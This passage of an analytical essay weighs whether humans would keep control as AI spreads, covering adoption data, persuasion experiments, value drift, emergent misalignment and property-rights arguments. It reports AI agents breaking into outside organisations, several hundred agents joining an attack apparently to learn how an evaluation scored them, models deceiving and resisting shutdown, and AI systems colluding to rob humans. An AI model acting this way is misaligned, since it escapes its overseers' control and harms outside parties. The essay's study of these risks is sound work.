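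Almost all of these figures come from one company, which has an interest in impressing investors and says it wants to warn the public. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on such voluntary and patchy disclosures. An AI developer is also likely to use AI far more than an ordinary employer does.

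### Ordinary companies

The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. Large firms have moved faster. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But fewer than two in five firms reported any effect on operating earnings. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations need years to reorganise around a new technology.

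Neither survey measures decisions. A bakery that uses AI to write its advertisements and a bank that lets AI refuse mortgages each count as one firm using AI. Data on how companies use a particular system come a little closer to measuring decisions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface involved automation, often including "full task delegation". A shop might have Claude translate 5,000 product descriptions that no employee reads. Claude would make thousands of small choices about wording, but the shop would have chosen the task and could go back to a human translator.

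Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026, draws on interviews with 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. According to a Japanese summary by HeadTopics, only two of them had cut jobs because of automation. About two thirds had hired fewer people because of AI, while ten had hired more. Companies that buy from Anthropic and agree to an interview may be more enthusiastic about AI than most. Even at these companies, the effects are far smaller than the fall in labour's share of income that Kulveit and colleagues expect.

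One of these customers, a law firm, noticed the problem that ruined the furniture maker. Once AI wrote first drafts, junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting. The firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. Firms can therefore keep their ability to check AI if they notice in time that they are losing it and will pay for the training.

### People who let AI run their lives

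The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to measuring choices, although mostly personal ones. It sampled conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings.

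For actions, a severe rating meant that the user had handed over many decisions in several areas of life. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations received this rating. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday things, which the researchers rated separately as treating the AI as an authority.

Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. People therefore rarely let Claude replace their own judgment in its largest single use. A count of tasks or hours would not show this difference.

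Most of these ratings describe a risk of harm. A patient who relies on her doctor runs a similar risk, but she loses nothing if he serves her interests. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm, such as regret over a message that Claude had written, in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in 1.5 million. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048%, or about 720. The real numbers are probably higher, since a person who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude.

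Users can stop using Claude at any time, so most of them keep the final say even after letting it choose. The exceptions are people who say they can no longer get through a day without it. The study covered only single conversations and could not follow users over months, so it cannot show how many are becoming this dependent.

### Ministers, judges and members of parliament

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. The decree on his new government made Rama responsible for creating and operating Diella. Its position is therefore a little like that of a child monarch, who holds an office while someone else exercises its powers. If officials always accepted an AI system's ranking of bids, the system would be choosing the contractors, whether or not it was called a minister.

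In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, consulted ChatGPT while deciding whether an insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment, and included its answers in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court later reviewed the case and ruled that judges may use AI for support but must not let it replace their own reasoning.

Undisclosed use may matter more than these well-known cases. Sharma and colleagues mention signs that British members of parliament use AI to help write their speeches. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects politicians to gradually become "passthroughs" for such systems. The parliamentary record would not show whether a politician who reads out an AI system's arguments agrees with every word or has never considered the alternatives.

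### How persuasive AI has become

In Grace, Young and Hart's argument, AI systems also take decisions that nobody gave them, because they are good at manipulating situations. Persuasion is part of that skill, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured it in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. The AI figure averages the first two experiments.

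| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public who did best in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

To help the debaters, the researchers let them choose the topics, gave them three weeks' notice and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have said in their place. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

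The AI lost its entire advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits and about 37 without them. The total number of claims predicted how far people's views shifted better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up. A slower exchange therefore gives people some protection, but it also removes much of what makes AI convenient.

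In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with less than 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. This was a real decision about money, though a very small one. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably discount this result, as they did the earlier experiment with a charity bonus.

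When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

In all these experiments people told the AI what to argue for. The results are strong evidence that AI systems can persuade, but not evidence about whether a system would use that skill for its own purposes. In the near term the skill gives more influence to whoever can deploy it and to the companies that decide which positions their models will defend, which would concentrate power among those people. Humans as a whole would be more likely to lose control if a system persuaded the people who supervise it. The fading of persuasive effects over time would offer supervisors little protection, because they talk to the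 system every day. But they would have more reason to be suspicious than people taking a paid online survey, and the experiments did not test anyone in their position.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, AI agents at two leading companies did things nobody had authorised. METR's investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in July's attack on Hugging Face, apparently in large part to find out how an evaluation was scoring them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. These incidents are better evidence than any experiment on persuasion that AI systems can make serious choices no person has given them.

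The developers then intervened. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after discovering what its models had done to Hugging Face. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions, and the company announced a much broader halt to the training and tool use of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

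The furniture maker could not have survived a month without its AI system. OpenAI stopped important work on its most valuable product, at considerable cost, and the systems did not prevent this. People at these companies still had the final say in 2026 when using these systems.

The pauses came late, however. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Each pause was also a single company's decision, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about rivals that would fall behind if they stopped alone. When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. No one has yet tested whether competing companies could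 keep to a joint pause for long.

### What would count as losing control

People could stay in control even if Claude led all of Anthropic's research, provided they could still recognise a bad result, reject it and carry on. They could also lose control with Claude leading only a quarter of the work, if that quarter included the monitoring systems and nobody could check those independently. People would have lost control if they tried to overrule an AI system and failed. For example, a company might order a pause and find that the systems kept running, or that it would go bankrupt before the pause ended. A government might reject an AI system's choice of contractor and find that no official still knew how to run a tender.

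By the time such an attempt fails, it may be too late to recover, so it would help to test people's control in advance. The number of results that supervisors reject is a poor test, because it falls both when the AI improves and when the supervisors stop reading. An employer could instead plant 100 known errors in an AI system's work. If supervisors caught 60 of them in February but only 10 in August, their control would have weakened, even if the system had become more accurate. The employer could also have one team work without AI for a week to see what the team could still do.

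Turan and others are trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. It would need results from tests like these, because adoption figures don't show whether a firm chooses to use AI or no longer has a choice.

### What AI researchers expect

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

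The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The two groups contained different people, which may explain some of the gap, but the result suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and that the wording influenced their answers. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. Someone who expects humans to live comfortably but with little influence might or might not call that "severe", so the answers can't be read as a forecast of gradual displacement.

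Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, or less willing if they thought such surveys pointless. The researchers surveyed are experts in building AI systems, but much of the argument is about how governments and markets would respond to those systems. They also answered before AI agents were doing much of the work at any AI company, and before any agent had broken into someone else's systems.

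## Whether AI values would differ from ours more than our descendants' values would

If people could no longer overrule AI systems, what they lost would depend on those systems' values. Hanson and others who see AI systems as our children have to show that AI values would be about as close to ours as our distant descendants' values would be. Because our great-great-grandchildren will also disagree with us, critics have to show that AI values would be much further from ours than theirs, not just different.

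The answer depends partly on when AI systems would take over. If they did so in twenty years, they would displace the people who would otherwise run the world in 2046, not our distant descendants. Those people are now between ten and sixty, and we already know roughly what they care about. Hanson could be right about the values of humans in 2500 and still be wrong about the choice between AI systems and people alive today, unless growth speeds up as much as he expects.

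Some differences in values also matter far more than others. A grandson might leave his grandfather's church, and a carer might be willing to let the grandfather starve. Each rejects one thing the grandfather values, but the carer is a much greater threat to him.

### How far human values have moved

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions since 1981. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to measure how far apart national averages were on the 40 value questions that appeared in every round, such as whether divorce is justifiable. The averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable.

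Australia and Pakistan show how this happened. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis considered obedience an important quality in a child. In the latest round, the figures were 18% and 49%. Acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan. An Australian and a Pakistani who gave similar answers about obedience in the first surveys could have grandchildren who strongly disagree about it. Any comparison between AI values and our descendants' values therefore depends on which descendants we mean.

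Jackson and Medvedev compare national averages, which mix old and young, so their figures do not measure the gap between parents and their children. On the questions where answers changed fastest, most of the divergence came in the first five rounds, after which it levelled off. Despite the divergence, almost every nation sampled moved in the same direction, according to *Cultures and Persons*. Values that put personal freedom above obedience rose, and they rose fastest in knowledge economies.

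Much of this change comes from younger people replacing older ones rather than from individuals changing their minds. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* cites research finding that American culture changes mainly in this way, with gay rights among the exceptions. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* describes values as fairly stable after childhood, but warns that researchers can't tell from a single survey whether older people differ because of their age or because of the times they grew up in.

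Studies of families measure the gap between generations more directly. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* draws on a 2019 survey of 1,811 American parents and one teenager aged 13 to 17 from each family. Among Republican parents, 81% had a Republican teenager, and 89% of Democratic parents had a Democratic one. Teenagers shared their parents' religion at similar rates, but adults were less likely to share the religion they were raised in. The adult figures below come from a separate 2015 survey of people raised in a single religion or in none.

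| Parents' religion | Teenagers who share it | Adults raised in it who still hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 82% | 79% |
| Catholic | 81% | 62% |
| None | 86% | 62% |

Small losses in each generation add up. If 80% of each generation kept their parents' religion and no family returned to one it had left, about 11% would still hold the original religion after ten generations, or roughly 250 years. At 62%, less than 1% would. Real families do return to old faiths, but the arithmetic supports Hanson's claim that our distant descendants may share few of our allegiances.

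Most parents might not mind much if their children's politics or religion differ from their own. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, only 35% of parents said it was extremely or very important that their children share their religious views, and 16% said so of their political views. They cared much more about raising children who were honest, ethical and hardworking. Political and religious affiliation are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of what parents most want to pass on.

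### What biology and upbringing hold constant

Children also resemble their parents for reasons other than teaching. In PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, Penn State professor Pete Hatemi criticizes researchers for treating agreement between parents and children as proof that parents passed on their views. A farmer and his son may vote the same way because they live in the same area and both sell milk.

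Unlike an AI system that learns from our books, our descendants also inherit our genes. Twin studies compare identical twins, who have nearly the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. According to *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions*, these studies attribute about 50% of the variation in several political attitudes to genetic differences. *Great minds think different* adds that this share tends to grow after young adults leave home, when they can choose surroundings that suit them.

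The 50% figure describes differences between people in one population, so it does not mean that half of human values are genetic. It also leaves out whatever nearly everyone shares. Twin studies can't detect a genetic influence on parents' love for their children if all the twins have the same genes for it.

The traits nearly everyone shares may matter most here. Human genes will change little in ten generations unless someone edits them. A baby born in 2300 will still feel hunger and pain, depend on adults for years and become attached to the people who look after it. In the *Iliad*, King Priam begs his son's killer for the body, and readers nearly three thousand years later understand him at once, though few of them believe in his gods or share his views on slavery. People in societies that abandoned unwanted infants still mourned when the children they had kept died.

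In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz relates a conversation in which Hanson suggests to Grace that human values could change to any degree, given enough time. That is plausible for people who edit their genes or copy their minds into computers, as Minsky hoped, but for people with ordinary brains and childhoods it goes well beyond the evidence. The surveys show large changes in attitudes to divorce and obedience, but pollsters never ask whether it is good that other people are alive, because they can take the answer for granted.

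### What training on human culture passes on

Hanson bases his case for AI on how people raise children. In a conversation Lantz relates, Hanson says adults pressure children to act as if they share our values, and eventually the children do share them. AI companies apply similar pressure to their systems, because products that act as if they share our values are more successful. Hanson adds in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AI systems will often have bodies like ours.

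In a later essay, Carlsmith gives another reason to expect AI values to somewhat resemble ours. Companies first train a model to predict a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn early what people mean by honesty or harm, and developers can then try to make it value honesty directly. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene, so they evolved desires for sex and sweet food instead. Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, goes further and argues that for a capable enough AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the machinery. He imagines an AI with a loving mother, playmates and a place in society, and disputes that it would turn out alien.

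However, someone can understand a value without holding it, as a con man understands honesty. Carlsmith points out that a machine devoted to making paperclips would be using a human concept. He thinks human concepts are more likely to shape an AI's motives if it learns them early, but he doesn't think early learning guarantees this.

Carlsmith objects to Hanson that doing a human job doesn't require human values. A spy who works as an embassy driver for ten years has to be punctual, discreet and kind to the ambassador's children, but doing the job well doesn't make him loyal. Because the driver is human, the ambassador can at least guess what else he wants, such as money, safety and a good life for his own family. If an AI driver had hidden aims, the ambassador would have much less basis for guessing them.

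*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the book's website, argues that an AI would not respond to a kindergarten as a child does, because its architecture and origins are so different. The page compares this with putting an AI through a Soviet training programme. The Soviet Union spent decades trying to raise selfless citizens, but human nature limited what teaching could do, and most people still wanted what people want elsewhere. If AI systems have no such nature, training might shape them more thoroughly than it shapes us, whether the training is good or bad.

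Even AI systems that start with human values might not keep them. In Quillette, Hanson also expects AI systems to spread into the space of possible minds and create "even more spectacular kinds of minds". The further they spread, the less they will resemble us. AI generations are also short. If a company replaced its model twice a year and each model kept 98% of the human values in the one before, 36% would remain after 25 years, or one human generation. The 98% is invented, and developers can correct each new model against human judgment. But if AI systems did most of the correcting, nothing would keep their values stable the way our genes do for ours.

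### Values that language models display

Researchers can't yet read a model's values directly, so they study what it says and chooses. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic examined 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week of February 2025, using another AI model to identify the values in Claude's replies. They found 3,307 values, and the most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of the conversations that called for a judgment, and strongly resisted them in 3%.

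These are the manners of a conscientious office worker, and they are much closer to a modern reader's values than an Athenian slaveholder's were. But Anthropic trained Claude to display them. The study covers mostly ordinary requests, in which an AI with strange aims would have little reason to act differently. A Claude model also did the rating, and it might have missed faults it shared.

Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues looked for values in AI models that nobody had intended. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives, and estimated how much each model valued each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to value a life in Pakistan more than one in China, and a life in China more than one in the United States. Few people would endorse that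 ranking, and OpenAI presumably didn't intend it. However, a person who thinks all lives count equally might also show a pattern if, like the models, they had to choose every time, and that pattern would be weak evidence of how they would treat anyone.

The most troubling result is that a model's character can change easily. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked it eight chosen questions about other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so. On a wider set of questions, fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class, so the model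 seems to have learned something about intent as well as about code.

A teenager who spends a summer forging sick notes may become a worse person, but nobody expects him to start recommending slavery, because his attachments, fears and memories keep most of his character in place. GPT-4o had learned from far more human writing than any child could read, yet brief training on bad examples still changed how it answered questions about human beings.

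The researchers recorded only what the model said, and most of its answers remained normal. Damage of this kind may also be easy to repair. Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples largely restored such a model. They traced the change to internal patterns associated with morally dubious characters. On that account, the training brought out a bad character from the many human ones the model had learned to play, rather than creating alien values.

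That fits Carlsmith's reading of the misbehaviour he had seen by 2025. Models had deceived people and resisted being shut down, but mostly for aims a person could recognise, such as finishing a task. He criticises people who treat each bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard but never treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. Even so, he finds it quite plausible that fully understanding these systems would reveal strange motives, and he found some of the private reasoning models produced in safety tests creepy.

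The evidence so far partly supports both sides. On everyday questions, models express values well within the human range, as Hanson predicts. But their values seem easier to change than a person's, and nobody has tested those values in a system that people could not overrule.

### Value fragility

Critics of succession often argue that AI values only slightly different from ours could ruin the future. Value fragility is the claim that small differences in values lead to very different worlds when someone pursues those values with extreme power. Carlsmith traces the idea to Yudkowsky, who wrote that value can shatter from "a single blow". For example, a future that kept everything we care about except our dislike of boredom might consist of one perfect experience repeated forever.

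This does not follow from imperfect agreement alone, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an AI system and humans each score a million options, and the AI picks the one it scores highest. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of a million such scores is about 4.9 on average, so each side could expect that score if it chose for itself. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, the AI's choice gets an average score from us of 0.9 × 4.9, or about 4.4, which is 90% of what we could expect by choosing ourselves. With a correlation of 0.5, we could expect half.

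Searching through more options doesn't reduce the share of the value we get. With a billion options, the best score rises to about 6, and if the AI's values have a correlation of 0.9 with ours, we still get 90% of it. An AI with merely imperfect values would then be a fairly good ruler. Its rule would be catastrophic only if the correlation broke down among the extreme options.

It could do so without anyone noticing. Suppose new technology makes a thousand strange options possible. The AI gives them an average score of 6, but our scores for them average 0 and are unrelated to the AI's. The AI now picks a strange option, and our expected gain falls from 4.4 to 0. Across all 1,001,000 options, the correlation between the AI's scores and ours is still about 0.88, so a test on randomly chosen options would barely reveal the problem. Specialists call this extremal Goodhart, after the economist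 Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

One reason to expect such a breakdown is that some of the things we value have always occurred together. Every friendly conversation used to involve people who could feel something. An AI that valued friendly conversation but didn't care about feeling would have agreed with us about the value of nearly every past conversation. If it controlled a galaxy, it might fill the galaxy with unfeeling programs chatting to each other, because they take few resources to run. This would satisfy the AI's values to an enormous degree without producing anything we value.

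An AI that shared all our values but weighted them differently would do much less damage than one that lacked one of them. In a simple example, we and an AI both care only about music and friendship, a unit of resources makes a unit of either, and neither side ever tires of them. The AI weights music at 0.55 and friendship at 0.45, and we do the reverse. With 100 units of resources, the AI makes only music, which is worth 45 to us. The most we could have gotten is 55, so we still get about 82% of the best possible outcome. If either side preferred some variety, we would lose even less.

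The question is therefore whether training would leave something out or only get the proportions wrong. Grace thinks critics have relied too much on examples of omission, and she compares learning values to learning faces. A written description of a face might omit the nostrils, but image generators, which learn from photographs, include them. This is a strong reply to the old idea that programmers would write a list of human values by hand, but it is weaker when a system searches for extremes. When researchers look for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network, they often get a noisy pattern that no person would recognise, even though the same network may sort ordinary photographs very well.

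Carlsmith concludes that people should avoid building AI that tries to make the distant future as good as possible by its own standards. He prefers systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which could be safe enough even with fairly strange motives. Similarly, a hospital can use an image classifier that processes scans differently from a doctor, as long as it classifies the scans it receives correctly. But this argument applies to AI that people still supervise, and it offers little reassurance about successors who choose their own goals.

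Yudkowsky now relies less on near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current methods are too crude to produce an AI with every human value except, say, a love of music. He expects instead that a system's values will look roughly right in training but favor very different outcomes in new situations. That worry seems closer to the thousand strange options than to the wrong proportions.

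### The same argument applied to people

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why value fragility should apply only to AI. The argument doesn't specify how small a difference in values must be to be harmless, and people's values differ too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with perfect happiness inside a simulation. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of a ruined future. If these friends still felt that way after long reflection and had as much power as a paperclip-maximizing AI, they would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as the AI would be.

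People whose values lead to similar choices in ordinary life can want opposite outcomes if given enough power. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both groups give to many of the same charities and read the same blogs, but with control of the universe, classical utilitarians might fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians might leave it empty. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area, which share a stretch of track before one goes north to Richmond and another goes south to Warm Springs.

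Selfishness causes conflict even between people with identical characters, because Bob wants a good life for Bob and Sally wants one for Sally. One response is that such wants are limited, since someone with a comfortable house and healthy children would gain little from owning extra galaxies. Carlsmith replies that if limited wants make people safe, developers could try to give AI systems limited wants too.

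Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that you could trust only your present self to rule the universe, because even your own values may shift slightly when you read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith does not believe this, and he thinks many people would use great power far better than an AI that maximizes paperclips would. He describes the extreme view to show where the reasoning leads unless someone adds a further premise, such as that most people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. He calls that premise a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

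A reader of the essay draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if adding powerful beings with different values made the world worse for us, population growth would too, because every birth adds someone with different values and reduces our share of power. He doubts that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, although his relative power would be ten times as great. He applies the same reasoning to a world of 80 billion agents, nine tenths of them AI systems of about human ability. He concludes that an argument needs revising if it implies that population growth is harmful.

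He is right that people can live better with a smaller share of power, since a larger population brings more inventors and more trade. But value fragility concerns someone who can reshape the world alone, and no newborn can do that. The reader also accepts that things might go badly if the AI systems were warlike, stood outside our culture or joined forces against humans, and the critics expect some or all of these conditions to hold.

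Other people's values are also less foreign to us than the comparison suggests. Most people care a little about strangers and keep their word at least some of the time when nobody is watching. If the next 72 billion people to arrive had no conscience, few of us would welcome them, even if they shared our tastes. Selfish people do still obey laws and trade honestly as long as others are strong enough to punish cheating, because cheating then usually leaves them worse off.

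Hanson can use value fragility to argue that our descendants' future would be as worthless to us as an AI future, but that would be a reason to control both. To recommend that we control neither, he needs values to be robust enough that successors who only roughly resemble us would still build a world we could admire.

The critics can't argue that any difference in values is fatal and also consider human successors safe. As Grace argued, they have to show that AI values would differ from ours more than people's values differ from each other. Carlsmith thinks they would, because AI minds differ from ours far more than human minds differ from each other. That is reasonable to expect of systems with no bodies, childhoods or genes, but it is a claim about how minds work, and the experiments on GPT-4o only partly support it.

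Carlsmith also suspects that much of the danger comes from imagining anyone, human or AI, with unlimited power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because no one can impose their values on everyone else. If AI systems remained one group among many, a moderate difference in values might be as tolerable as the difference between Australians and Pakistanis. If they held nearly all the power, what happened to humans would depend on how much those systems cared about them.

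## Whether what protects the old from the young would protect humans from AI

An eighty-year-old widow with a house and a pension lives safely among millions of younger people who could easily take both. Most of them have never met her, many disagree with her about religion and marriage, and none needs her work. If whatever protects her would also protect humans from far more capable AI systems, people could live well beside such systems without sharing many of their values.

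In *The Age of Em*, his book about an economy run by copies of human brains, Hanson calls it a "reasonable hope" that ordinary humans will become "the retirees of this new world". A critic on Econlib (2016) thinks his argument is "much weaker than it looks". Who is right depends on why the young leave the old alone, because some of their reasons would apply to AI systems and others would not.

### Affection

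Hanson gave a talk to about seventy retired people and reported in *Retiring Humans* that many of them thought only empathy stops younger people from killing retirees and taking their property. He believes there are economic reasons too. Affection can't be the whole explanation, since pension funds pay retirees on time whether or not anyone likes them.

Affection matters more when a government turns on people who cannot work, though it gave disabled patients in Nazi Germany far too little protection. The government began killing them in 1939, and protests by relatives and churchmen helped to push Hitler into officially halting the programme in August 1941. By then it had killed about 70,000 people, and doctors went on killing patients in secret.

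AI systems have no family ties to humans. Developers can try to train them to care about people, but brief training on bad examples made GPT-4o talk about enslaving humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on Hanson's views, points out that it is hard to tell what law would achieve without compassion, because everyone we can study lives among compassionate people. It suggests looking at groups that many people would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. These groups fare worse than others but probably much better than they would without law, though the essay offers this only as an impression.

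### Laws that the strong also need

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson thinks humans should choose their robots as they would choose a country to retire in if they had to leave their own. They would look for low prices, people they liked and safety from theft. They would hardly study how the locals answer the World Values Survey, and they would gain nothing by choosing a country of weak or stupid people. Hanson expects human skills to be worth little once robots are vastly more capable than people, so humans will need the robots to respect human property. If the robots use the same law among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in "whatever weird world they conjure".

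*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why the strong might keep such a law. The members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked, so a gang that robs a weak family faces a group much stronger than itself. To rob the family safely, the gang must first win over most of the group, and must do so in secret because anyone it approaches may report it.

Suppose a hundred AI systems are equally powerful and humans have almost no power. A system trying to rob humans needs 50 allies for a majority. If each potential ally has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none does is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). If only three systems hold all the power, the plotter needs one ally and has a 95% chance of keeping the secret. Human safety in this example depends on how many independent systems hold power. Fifty copies of one model might count as a single ally, because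 if the first copy joins the plot, the others probably will too.

Robbing one group can also make everyone else's property less safe. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, asks why the other forty-nine American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could change the Constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because people elsewhere would fear being next and stop investing.

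Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, which took factories from their owners and grain from peasants. Filan (2026) interviewed him about it in *48*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy does not explain all of these declines.

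The Bolsheviks took property from people who were growing the food and running the factories. Filan objects that humans who produce nothing are different, because AI systems could take their property without losing any output. The systems would exclude only these humans and go on protecting everyone useful.

American slavery gives this objection some support. For over two centuries, the law in the South treated enslaved people as property and denied them nearly all property of their own. Because the rule applied by race, white landowners did not fear that they would be next, and they kept buying land and lending to one another with confidence. A rule that allowed only humans to be robbed might likewise give AI systems no reason to fear for their own property.

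### Whether AI systems expect to grow old

If a young man helps pass a law that lets people take the savings of eighty-year-olds, it will apply to him one day. A landowner who robs people of another race doesn't face that risk, because he can be sure he will never become one of them.

Assadi thinks obsolescence could give AI systems a similar reason for restraint. Suppose there are three kinds of AI system, A, B and C, from least to most capable. If B and C took human property because humans had become useless, A would realise that better systems will one day make it useless too. It would then have a reason to oppose the robbery, even if it cared nothing for humans.

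This works only if A owns property, expects to exist after it stops being useful, and cares what happens to it then. Today's models own nothing, so they have no savings to support them after a company retires them. Filan points out that developers would rather build workers with no wish to retire. Engineers might also keep upgrading A so that it never becomes obsolete.

Assadi replied that in that case engineers might keep upgrading humans as well. Filan doubted this would be as easy, because engineers can record everything an AI system learns from and inspect each of its artificial neurons. He agreed that a digital copy of a human brain would be just as easy to work on. That would help people who wanted to become software, as Minsky did, but not those who preferred to stay as they are.

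### Whether AI systems would act together

Hanson's defenders expect AI systems to be as divided as clever people, who have never united against everyone else. A system that runs a shipping company might side with its human customers against a rival company's system. Assadi adds that most ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war. He sees no reason to expect all AI systems to unite against all humans rather than form alliances that include both.

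The comparison with clever people is too comforting. Clever people have parents, children and friends who are less clever, and who would be among the victims if the clever turned on everyone else. They also depend on other people to grow their food and repair their roofs. AI systems that could do all the work would have no human relatives and would not need human labor.

Intelligence also varies by small steps, so no clear line separates clever people from everyone else. A reader of *Retiring Humans* replied to Hanson that robots would have a much clearer characteristic to organise around. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why that is dangerous. If the line between AI systems and humans is obvious, each system can expect the others to join its side, so none has to risk recruiting them in secret. Each can also expect the others to rob only humans.

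In 2010, Hanson suggested two things as precautions: making the distinction between humans and machines less prominent, and having both rely on the same institutions to keep the peace. He repeats them in *Chalmers Reply #2*. Assadi would let AI systems earn wages and own property, because systems without rights would have a common cause. He mentions Haiti, where formerly enslaved people won a war of independence and their leader, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

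The best evidence so far on whether AI systems act together is July's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but most of them joined the attack, and it went ahead without the roughly 500 that did not. All the agents came from one company and were working on the same kind of evaluation, so the attack is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. It does suggest that separating similar agents is not enough to make them independent.

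### Votes and gradual handover

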